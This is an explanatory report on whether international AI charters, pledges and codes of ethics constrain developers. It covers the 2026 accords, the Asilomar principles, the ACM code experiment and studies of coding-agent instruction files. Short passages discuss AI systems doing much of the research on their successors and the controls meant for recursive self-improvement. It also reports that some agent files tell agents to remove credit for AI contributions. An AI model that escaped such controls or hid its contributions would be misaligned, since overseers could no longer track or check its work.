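# International AI charters and declarations: what principles documents have achieved and whether they constrain developers

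## What counts as an AI charter, and how a text without penalties could change conduct

An AI charter, loosely defined, is a public text about how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, companies and governments have issued hundreds of them since 2017, including four prominent ones within eleven weeks in late 2026. The first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared on 21 September. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The call urges mandatory testing and has the backing of the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Eight days later, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety promises (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN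 #83*, 2026). A Paris Call followed on 9 November, and the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026).

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the companies' promises "morally binding", but that the White House announced no means of enforcing them. The Ditchley Foundation says it does not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". The 21 governments want testing to be mandatory, but their appeal does not require it. It is harder to say whether a text that no court will enforce can still change what AI companies do.

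### Kinds of text

A charter is a founding or framework text meant to guide later decisions, and the title is a poor guide to its legal force. The United Nations Charter is a treaty, while the OpenAI Charter of 2018 (441 words, according to Hagendorff's 2019 paper *The Ethics of AI Ethics*) is one company's statement of its own aims.

Many AI texts are principles documents, which list general aims or values, such as safety or transparency, and usually don't define what would count as meeting them. Microsoft's ran to 75 words when Hagendorff examined it. Other examples are the Dumfries House Principles and the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. A declaration, such as the September call, is a joint public statement by governments, companies or individuals that creates no legal duty. In a voluntary commitment, a named company promises to take stated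 steps but faces no legal penalty for failing to do so. Commitments are easier to check than principles. An outsider can find out whether a company hired an auditor, but to judge whether it respected human dignity, they must first decide what that requires.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* sorts texts by whom they address. It lists the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's paper on AI and privacy as a recommendation and Deutsche Telekom's guidelines as a voluntary commitment. The distinction matters because a company that ignores someone else's advice has not broken a promise, as it would by violating its own commitment.

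Lawyers call all of these soft law, meaning norms that states, international bodies or industries set and that courts cannot directly enforce. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant also includes private standards, professional codes and certification schemes, and treats the lack of direct enforcement as the core weakness of soft law.

Unlike a charter, a treaty creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. The clearest example for AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Once enough states have ratified the convention for it to enter into force, those states must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

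Even so, the convention affects developers only indirectly, because its duties fall on states. For private companies, each state may choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking other suitable measures. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is mostly out of scope, and national security activities are exempt. States report to a conference of the parties, which has no power to fine a company. So a text can have full legal force and still change little about a frontier developer's daily decisions. Most of the interest in voluntary texts rests on the possibility that a text without legal force might change those decisions.

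### The size of the genre

Three studies counted these texts during and after the rush to publish them in the late 2010s. None covers the texts of 2026, and all three first appeared before AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, the policies in which a company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 AI ethics documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency came up in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in six.

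The agreement is weaker than those figures suggest, because the issuers meant different things by the same word. On transparency, some wanted companies to disclose source code, others the data they use, and others only the fact that they use AI. Jobin and colleagues also found that audits were proposed mainly by data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while technical solutions were proposed mostly by the private sector. Hagendorff compared 21 of the better-known guidelines and found that the most common aims, such as accountability, privacy and fairness, are those for which engineers already have or can build a technical fix.

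In the widest count, Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University reported 634 soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. Governments and other public bodies created 36%. A companion article, *Soft law 2.0*, breaks down the total by type: 344 recommendations or strategies, 158 sets of principles, 60 standards, and smaller numbers of professional codes, partnerships and certification schemes. Only 12 were voluntary moratoriums or bans.

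About 30% of the 634 programmes publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. In *Soft law 2.0*, a mechanism can be staff training, an internal committee, a budget line, a senior manager who champions the programme, or verification by outsiders. So the share that let anyone outside the organisation check compliance must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a later review by the Brazilian philosopher Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200 documents and classed 98% as soft law. About 4.5% proposed binding rules (some documents did both), and 2% offered developers practical tools. Almost two thirds dated from 2017 to 2019, so publication had peaked before the review.

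Codes of ethics bind people in some fields. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) compares AI with medicine, drawing on earlier work by the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt. Doctors share a goal, the patient's health, and a tradition of professional duty that goes back to the Hippocratic oath. They also need a licence, which they can lose. Software engineers in most places need no licence, and their professional associations cannot stop anyone from writing code. For an AI text to change conduct, something else has to give developers a reason to follow it, as the risk of losing a licence does for doctors.

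### Five routes to an effect

The most obvious way a charter without penalties could change conduct is through reputation. A company that publishes a promise gives critics a standard to judge it by, and if it breaks the promise it may lose customers, recruits or the goodwill of officials. Hagendorff considers this sanction weak. *Soft law 2.0* considers it stronger, provided that independent outsiders certify, rank or monitor the companies. That condition is hard to meet in AI because much of the conduct at issue happens inside the company, and it can't affect the company's reputation unless people find out about it. Such conduct includes how long the company tested a model, what the model did in the tests and who objected to the release.

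A text can also give rivals a standard to coordinate on. Suppose two developers are each willing to spend three extra months on safety tests if the other does the same, but each holds back for fear of being the only one. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Doubt about the rival is the only obstacle, and a public text that both sign may remove it. But if each developer would rather skip the tests whatever the other does, because the one that skips them gains customers, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Signatures alone would not change their conduct, and they would need inspection or a penalty. It is not obvious which game AI companies are playing, and their own statements are little help, because a signatory would have reason to profess unity in either. After the White House meeting, for example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of developers "moving together as one",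 according to Duball's report.

Once a shared standard exists, third parties can require compliance with it, which may be the most promising way for a text without penalties to change conduct. Leading journals will not publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed the field's agreed standards. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* presents this as soft law that is enforced, in this case by journals. *Soft law 2.0* suggests that insurers and grant-making bodies could also enforce standards. AI developers depend much less on journals than biologists do, so this approach would need an equivalent gatekeeper for AI.

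Staff are a third source of pressure, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can leave. A written promise lets them object to a decision by quoting the company's own words, which is easier than objecting on private moral grounds. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military AI project, after employees protested. Hagendorff cites this as a departure from purely commercial logic, but grants that fear for the company's reputation could also explain it. In practice these sources of pressure overlap, and it is seldom clear from a single case which one made a company back down.

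Voluntary texts can also serve as templates for later law, because officials drafting a statute or treaty look for wording that already has support. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) surveyed existing guidelines for the committee that did the preparatory work on the Council of Europe's convention, before member states began to negotiate it. The White House accord might also become a basis for law, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

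A voluntary text can also forestall legislation. Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who set up an age-rating system to avoid government interference. The threat of regulation led them to change their conduct. A voluntary text seems likely to achieve more when legislators are ready to act if it fails than when everyone knows they will not.

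The remaining route is consumer law. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s 1983 standard, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. This applies even to promises a company makes voluntarily. In 2011, for example, the FTC charged that Facebook had broken its own privacy promises. Facebook accepted an order to stop, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

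The FTC's power to act against deceptive promises is the nearest thing to a legal penalty that a voluntary text can attract in the United States, but it has several limits. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an order or a specific rule. The promise must also be definite enough to be false, such as a promise to commission an outside audit rather than a hope that AI will serve humanity. A promise about internal testing may be too remote from what consumers buy to count as material, although a company that sells shares must also avoid misleading its investors. Finally, the agency must choose to act. Duball noted that Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

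### Two reasons for doubt

Suppose a survey finds that companies that signed a safety pledge test their models more thoroughly than companies that did not. The pledge may have had no influence if companies that were already careful signed because it required little change, while careless ones stayed away. This is called a selection effect. The problem gets worse when future signatories help draft the pledge, since they have an incentive to fit the wording to what they already do. High compliance is then weak evidence that the pledge changed their conduct.

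Another worry is ethics washing, which means publishing principles to win trust or avert regulation without changing conduct. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues recorded the suspicion that companies were using such texts to escape regulation altogether. Hagendorff goes further and argues that industry guidelines give legislators the impression that self-governance is enough, and that companies can answer calls for binding rules by pointing to their membership of bodies such as the Partnership on AI, an association that includes Amazon, Apple and Google. The argument rests mainly on incentives, which are easier to establish than whether a guideline caused a law to fail. If it is right, the stakes are higher than with selection, where a text is useless because it merely attracts developers who already behave well. A text that displaces a law leaves the public worse off than if it had never been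 written.

### What it means to constrain a developer

A text constrains a developer if it leads the developer to make a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made, whether by acting or by refraining. The sacrifice might be a late release, a lost contract, computing power spent on tests or the embarrassment of publishing a bad result. A company that signs a pledge to publish a safety policy it has already written sacrifices nothing and does only what it would have done anyway. This definition is deliberately narrower than influence. A principles document might give engineers a shared vocabulary or teach them a good habit that is easy to adopt. That would be worth having, but it would not show that the document could hold a company back when it had a financial incentive to go ahead.

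It is hard to show that a company did something it "would not otherwise have done", because nobody can observe how the same company would have behaved had it not signed. Dates can help rule out an effect, since a text did not cause a practice that is older than it, unless the company changed course during the negotiations to prepare. Comparing signatories with other companies helps more, if the comparison measures how much each group changed after the signing and not just how well each behaves now. The comparison can still mislead if the signatories were already improving faster.

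A third-party audit shows whether a company did what it said, but not why. The best evidence of motive is internal emails, board minutes or testimony in which people cite the text as their reason for choosing the more expensive option. Such records surface mostly through leaks, lawsuits and former employees, so they over-represent failures. Cases in which someone quoted the charter and won the argument are less likely to be reported. The New York Times, for example, in a September 2026 story that Duball summarised, drew on OpenAI emails that came to light because staff warnings about security had gone unheeded.

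The best evidence of whether a promise constrains a developer comes when keeping it would hurt the developer's interests. If the developer visibly gives something up to keep it, that is good evidence of constraint, particularly if rivals that made no such promise took the more profitable course. Rewriting the promise that same month is evidence against constraint, but it isn't conclusive, because the old wording may have restrained the developer for years and changing it publicly may also harm the developer.

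## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use AI. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published them in January 2017 after a conference at Asilomar, a meeting centre on the Californian coast. Several people who now run leading AI companies attended. Developers have had almost ten years in which the principles could have constrained their work.

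### How the conference wrote them

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers compiled views on how to manage AI from existing reports and merged those that overlapped. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees for changes and additions. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who took part, told the Future of Life Institute that the result was "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House.

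At the conference, from 5 to 8 January, small groups worked through the revised list. They wrote some new principles and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled all participants on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

The 90% threshold let just over a tenth of the room block any proposal, and developers made up a good part of the room. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists speakers from Google, DeepMind, Facebook, OpenAI, IBM, Apple and Baidu, and the scientific organising committee included senior researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM. A rule that would have heavily burdened those companies had little chance of passing. It is unclear whether anyone proposed one, because the Institute's account of the drafting does not list the versions that failed. By contrast, a text at a 2025 biotechnology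 summit needed the endorsement of only 10% of attendees, and 27 qualified, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. A 10% threshold lets through proposals that some attendees dislike, which a 90% threshold is bound to remove.

Signing was a separate, optional step. Grebey, in *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*, counted 892 AI or robotics researchers and 1,445 others soon after publication. By June 2023 the total had reached 5,720, of whom 1,797 were AI and robotics researchers, according to the resolution text in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023). More than two thirds of the signatories therefore came from outside the field. They all signed as individuals, so the signature of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, did not commit DeepMind to anything.

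Elon Musk, who helped pay for the conference and founded the AI company xAI six years later, also signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended, as did Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI. Neither Altman nor Amodei is among the prominent signatories the Institute named in 2018, and attendees did not have to sign.

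### What the principles ask of developers

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. The first five principles cover the goals, funding and culture of AI research. The next thirteen cover ethics and values, including safety, privacy, human control and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five cover longer-term issues and concern AI far more capable than any that existed in 2017.

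Most of the principles don't specify who should act. Under principle 14, for example, AI should benefit as many people as possible, but no particular company is given a task. Only principle 5, on avoiding races, is addressed directly to the people building AI. Development teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Principle 22 is more strongly worded. AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth in their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". (Only three of the 23 principles use the word "must".) Under principle 23, superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, should be developed only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

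None of the three principles defines its terms, so it is unclear what counts as a safety standard, a strict measure or a benefit to all humanity. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Institute, defended this vagueness when Gizmodo asked about the goal of "beneficial intelligence". "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he said, adding that the point was to get developers thinking about consequences at all. That is a reasonable aim for a first attempt, but the vague wording makes the principles very hard to break.

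People who disagreed about which problems mattered most could still sign the principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed the principle against assuming limits on future AI, but then told the Institute that the principle "bothers me" because it implied that superhuman AI was an urgent problem. Weld worried more about job losses and terrorists.

### California's endorsement and the Institute's change of approach

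The principles came closest to law in California. In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the State Assembly, introduced a resolution to support them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. Kiley told Techwire that the signatories included the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple. The Assembly passed the resolution in June and the Senate in August, with no votes against. Plural's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors.

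A concurrent resolution of this kind records the opinion of both houses and creates no duties. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the vote historic but acknowledges that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kiley said the endorsement would help to reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI, although the principles warn against racing.

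In 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, tried to renew the endorsement with an almost identical resolution. It passed the Assembly by 74 votes to none and went to the Senate Judiciary Committee nine days later, but did not advance further. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, lists no organisation in support or opposition. ChatGPT was seven months old and AI was widely covered in the news, yet no developer had registered a position, presumably because they expected the resolution to impose no burden on them. Bills with practical consequences did worse in the same session. One on automated decision tools and another to create a state AI office both stalled in appropriations committees.

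There is even less evidence that companies have used the principles internally. The OpenAI Charter of 2018 has similar language about races and the benefit of humanity, but it does not cite the principles, and several of the same people took part in both discussions. Shared authorship and concerns would explain the similarity as well as influence would.

The Institute has since made blunter demands. In March 2023 it called on AI labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and in September 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The 2025 statement has drawn over 106,000 signatures, compared with 5,720 for the Asilomar principles. The Institute has also looked beyond experts for support. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presents a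 declaration from a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said in February 2026 that public safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to act. The Institute, which organised the best-known set of voluntary AI principles, seems to have concluded that they are not enough.

Others still find the format useful. In April 2026, the secretariat of a conference at the same site adopted the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026) after discussions among more than 100 experts.

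### Race avoidance and self-improving AI in 2026

Competition between AI companies is intense and open. In November 2026 Musk said that xAI's next model was "not as good" as one of Anthropic's and predicted that the model after it would overtake Anthropic within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK article *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. Principle 5, which is narrower than its title, allows teams to race provided that they cooperate to stop one another from cutting corners on safety. Musk's forecast is evidence of a race, but it contains no information about how xAI tests its models, so it is a reason to suspect corner-cutting but does not show that xAI breached the principle.

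A request by AI company staff in July 2026 is better evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anca Dragan, who signed the Asilomar principles as a Berkeley professor and now leads AI safety at Google DeepMind, also signed. The signatories evidently care about the problem that principle 5 addresses, but they would have had less need to ask a government for help if active cooperation between the companies had been working. Their request fits an assurance game in which a list of shared values had not reassured anyone.

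Principle 22 is easier to test, because the situation it describes is now much less hypothetical. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

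Whether this triggers the principle depends on how the principle is read. Anthropic could argue that it did not design Claude "to recursively self-improve", since engineers choose the projects and review the results, but on that reading almost no commercial model would ever qualify. A reading closer to the drafters' evident worry would already require strict controls at a company whose AI does a fast-growing share of the work on its successor.

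Anthropic does have at least one control aimed at this kind of work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 2026, Amodei announced that as an experiment the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is a real but small sacrifice, and the principle sets no standard for judging whether it is "strict". No evidence connects the wait with the principle. Such measures more likely derive from the safety frameworks that companies began to publish in 2023, some of which set thresholds for AI that can do AI research. Amodei was at Asilomar and may well have picked up the idea there, but by 2017 the danger of self-improving AI was already a familiar topic among AI safety researchers, so he could have encountered it elsewhere.

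### The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA

The Institute's choice of venue recalled an earlier and much more effective meeting. In 1973, scientists at a research conference began to worry that recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms, might produce self-propagating hazards such as bacteria with new toxins or antibiotic resistance. The conference organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, and *Science* printed the letter, as David Baltimore recounts in NIH's *Session I Keynote Baltimore* (2022). In July 1974 an Academy committee called on researchers to suspend a large category of experiments. A commentary republished by the Center for Genetics and Society says the halt was unprecedented in basic research, "but it worked".

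About 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They recommended matching the physical and biological barriers around each experiment to its estimated risk, and postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that built on these recommendations and made compliance a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to review the work. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval, the NIH cut his funding.

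The grant condition mattered because rival laboratories depended on the same funder, so a biologist who followed the rules no longer had to trust a rival's good intentions. The recommendations were also specific enough to enforce, since an official could check whether a laboratory had the right containment for a given experiment.

No funder had comparable power over AI developers in 2017. The largest developers were rich or had rich backers, so they did not need public grants. The Future of Life Institute gave research grants and held a workshop for its recipients just before the conference, but they were mostly academics studying safety and ethics, and it had no money to withhold from Google. The NIH's conditions did not bind private companies either, and companies followed the guidelines voluntarily if at all, but in 1975 the biotechnology industry had barely begun. The 1975 meeting would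 be a closer parallel if drug companies had already been selling recombinant products and competing to develop the next one.

### Making the subject respectable

Perhaps none of this is a fair test of the principles. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers said they hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". On this view, the text was meant to make it acceptable for serious researchers to talk about the dangers of advanced AI, and constraints could come later. The organisers also wanted conduct to change eventually, since they warned, in a passage Grebey quotes, that "default" behaviour could violate the principles, but the subject may have had to become respectable first.

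There is first-hand evidence that the conference helped AI safety research gain acceptance. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Siskind, who attended, calls it partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". The audience especially liked a talk that urged researchers to break the taboo on the topic, in which the speaker told of a postdoctoral researcher who had kept an interest in it secret. Hearing prominent scientists applaud such a talk could have made a difference to someone like that. By 2023 the taboo had largely gone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories of a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction.

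It is unclear how much of that change is due to the principles. The Institute had organised an open letter on beneficial AI in 2015, which attracted thousands of signatures, so the subject was gaining respectability before anyone drafted the 23 principles. The 2023 warning appeared six months after the release of ChatGPT, which had persuaded many people that powerful AI was close. The applause that Siskind described was for a talk, from an audience that had already agreed to spend several days on the subject. The conference probably sped up a shift already under way among researchers, while the text gave participants something to show to outsiders such as Kiley.

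Lin told Gizmodo in 2017 that norms can govern behaviour without legal penalties. Lin's example was the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not joined but obeyed for fear of condemnation. The comparison is weaker now, because in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine. Even before then, violations of the landmine norm were easier to detect than violations of the Asilomar principles, because the norm forbids a particular object and everyone can tell when a government has sent one.

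Agreement on the AI principles was also shallower than the signatures implied. In 2017, Facebook's head of AI endorsed the principles, under which developers must plan for "catastrophic or existential risks". Six years later, the Center for AI Safety sought support for a single sentence about extinction and noted that leaders from Meta, as Facebook is now called, had not signed.

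## The ACM code experiment and studies of working developers

In 2018, researchers at North Carolina State University tested whether reading a set of principles changes what a developer decides. They compared people who had read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, with similar people who had not. Nobody made such a comparison for the Asilomar principles, so their history can't settle the question. The ACM code covers computing in general, but AAAI, a scientific society for AI, adapted its own professional code from it.

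### The experiment

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, also read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The control group read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

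Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, or vignettes, and for each chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure. Most came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The researchers favoured vignettes that people in a pilot study had disagreed on, since a code adds little when the answer is obvious.

One vignette resembles a dispute between Waymo and Uber, in which an engineer took self-driving car code home from Waymo and soon left for Uber. Participants could copy data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Of the 49 professionals who saw the ACM code, 41 (84%) chose to stay, five would have taken the data home and three were unsure. In the control group of 56, 47 (also 84%) chose to stay, six would have taken the data and three were unsure. Students were more cautious, with 27 of the 29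 who saw the ACM code and 32 of the 34 in the control group choosing to stay.

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. They tracked the students' use of the web page with the full code, and the result held when they excluded two students who had barely looked at it. They did not track the professionals, so it is unclear how many read the full text.

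Another vignette resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software kept a diesel car's pollution within legal limits only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written such software, 21 in each group. At the end of the questionnaire, participants could mention any news stories they had recognised, and 19 students and one professional named the Volkswagen case. None of the 19 students would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

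McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious examples may influence developers where a code does not. Anandayuvaraj (2022), in a review with the same title as the paper, *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, points out that the sample was very small. Students were also not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow news about corporate misconduct may already care more about it.

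### How much the null result shows

The control group had also just read that ethics mattered to their employer. The experiment therefore measured what the text of the code adds to a general reminder about ethics. It did not test developers who were told nothing about ethics.

The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. With groups of 49 and 56, it could reliably detect only a shift of about 27 percentage points or more on a vignette that divides people evenly. It would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the mind of one developer in ten. On one vignette about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 28 of the 56 without it. That gap alone would be statistically significant. But the researchers made 22 comparisons, of which about one should look significant by chance, and the gap was no longer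 significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Participants reported what they would do, and nothing depended on their answers. The researchers had considered asking about real decisions, but people in their pilot interviews were reluctant to discuss them. It is easy to give principled answers without a deadline or a manager, with or without a code, so the questionnaire may have hidden a difference that would appear at work. On the other hand, if the code does not sway people when they have nothing to lose by following it, it seems unlikely to do so when they might lose a promotion.

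The experiment also did not test one of the more plausible uses of a code, which is to give employees something to quote to a manager. According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen engineers objected to management about the emissions software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. A questionnaire that people answer alone cannot show whether a written code would have strengthened the engineers' position inside the company.

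In the closest follow-up, *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) ran a larger randomised trial, with 225 students and professionals in information technology, and gave the experimental group a livelier, multimedia version of the 2018 ACM code. They found no significant difference between the groups' answers to ethical dilemmas and questions about their own morals. They describe their intervention as passive and recommend testing more active ones. Two null results from separate teams make it unlikely that showing people the code has a large immediate effect. Neither team tested years of teaching or a code that an employer enforces.

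A code's effect may depend on enforcement. McNamara and colleagues cite six experiments in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis in which codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. This difference could partly be a selection effect, since a company that enforces its code probably cared about conduct already.

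Hagendorff read the ACM experiment more boldly, as showing that codes have almost no effect and do not change professionals' behaviour. The title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, similarly overstates the result. The experiment did not measure behaviour, and failing to detect an effect in a sample of this size does not prove that there is none.

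Hagendorff's wider critique does not depend on the experiment. Hagendorff argues that AI companies prize speed, while engineers get no systematic training in ethics and lack the standing to raise concerns, so the easiest course is to ignore ethics. The guidelines offer little help, since only two of the 21 that Hagendorff compared contain any technical explanation. Hagendorff recommends "microethics", which deals with concrete practices, such as using a standard datasheet to record how people collected a set of training data and what they meant it for.

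### What developers report

Interviews give some support to the idea that principles are too remote from daily work. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI, ranging from firms with fewer than 25 employees to one with more than 100,000. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their AI development practices did not take it into account.

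The word "ethics" was part of the difficulty. One chief technology officer avoided it because everyone understood it differently and could decide it was irrelevant to them. The interviewers got further with practical questions. For instance, all five companies were concerned about transparency, and three had taken clear steps to help their own developers understand how their systems worked. So the unanimous "no" probably understates what the companies did, although they were not doing it because of a set of principles.

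A developer of medical software had a more practical view of ethics because regulation in that field was strict. Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation forces developers to take ethical issues into account and makes them more aware of them. The interview supports only the first claim. The developer said that staff thought about ethics "even less" because the rules were already so clear. That may be fine if the rules are good, but it leaves staff less prepared for problems the rules don't cover.

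In a later, larger survey, Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022, *AI Ethics*) questioned 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries. In contrast to the earlier interviews, 77% said their organisations considered ethics in their AI processes or were developing policies on it. Awareness may have grown since those interviews, but people whose employers take an interest in AI ethics may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

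The most widely recognised obstacle was a lack of ethical knowledge (82% of respondents), followed by the absence of legal frameworks (70%) and of monitoring bodies (69%). Khan and colleagues took their list of obstacles from earlier literature, so the figures measure agreement with each suggestion, not what respondents would have named unprompted. Legal practitioners were the largest group, at 29% of the sample, and may be quicker than engineers to notice a missing law.

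Knowing the principles does not seem to be enough to apply them. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of 100 AI practitioners by Pant and colleagues. Most were familiar with AI ethics but still had trouble applying it. Barriers included differing interpretations of ethics and limited knowledge of AI itself.

These studies consistently show that developers lack a reliable way to turn a principle into a design decision. They provide less evidence about commercial pressure, which Hagendorff considers the deeper cause. A developer may find it easier to tell a researcher that the team lacked knowledge than that a manager overruled it to meet a deadline.

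### Instructions for coding agents

Developers now also write configuration files with standing instructions for AI coding agents, programs that write and change software with varying degrees of human supervision. These files are useful evidence because developers write them to get work done, not to impress an interviewer.

Gao and colleagues collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a statement as ethics-related if it matched any of the eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles that the Australian government published in 2019. Two AI models classified the files, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

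They found at least one ethics-related statement in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Accountability was the most common principle, appearing in 20.6% of files. Transparency appeared in 16.0%, privacy or security in 15.1%, and reliability or safety in 14.4%. Only 5.6% of files mentioned fairness, and 0.6% mentioned the wellbeing of people, society or the environment.

This overlap with the principles does not show that they had any influence. A rule to keep passwords out of published code matches the privacy principle, but a developer who had never heard of AI ethics might well write it too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the statements may simply reflect good engineering practice.

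The rules also mostly concern people close to the work. Gao and colleagues read 702 samples in detail and found that 57% mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of a project's community. Only 20% mentioned the software's end users or society. None of the 93 files they read on fairness dealt with discrimination or bias. Those files asked agents, for example, to make text translatable or software usable for people with disabilities.

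Coverage of accountability was similarly narrow. Of 95 files on that subject, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, but only 15 called for a person to review its output. On transparency, 15 files covered whether to credit AI for its contributions, and six of them included instructions to leave out or remove the credit.

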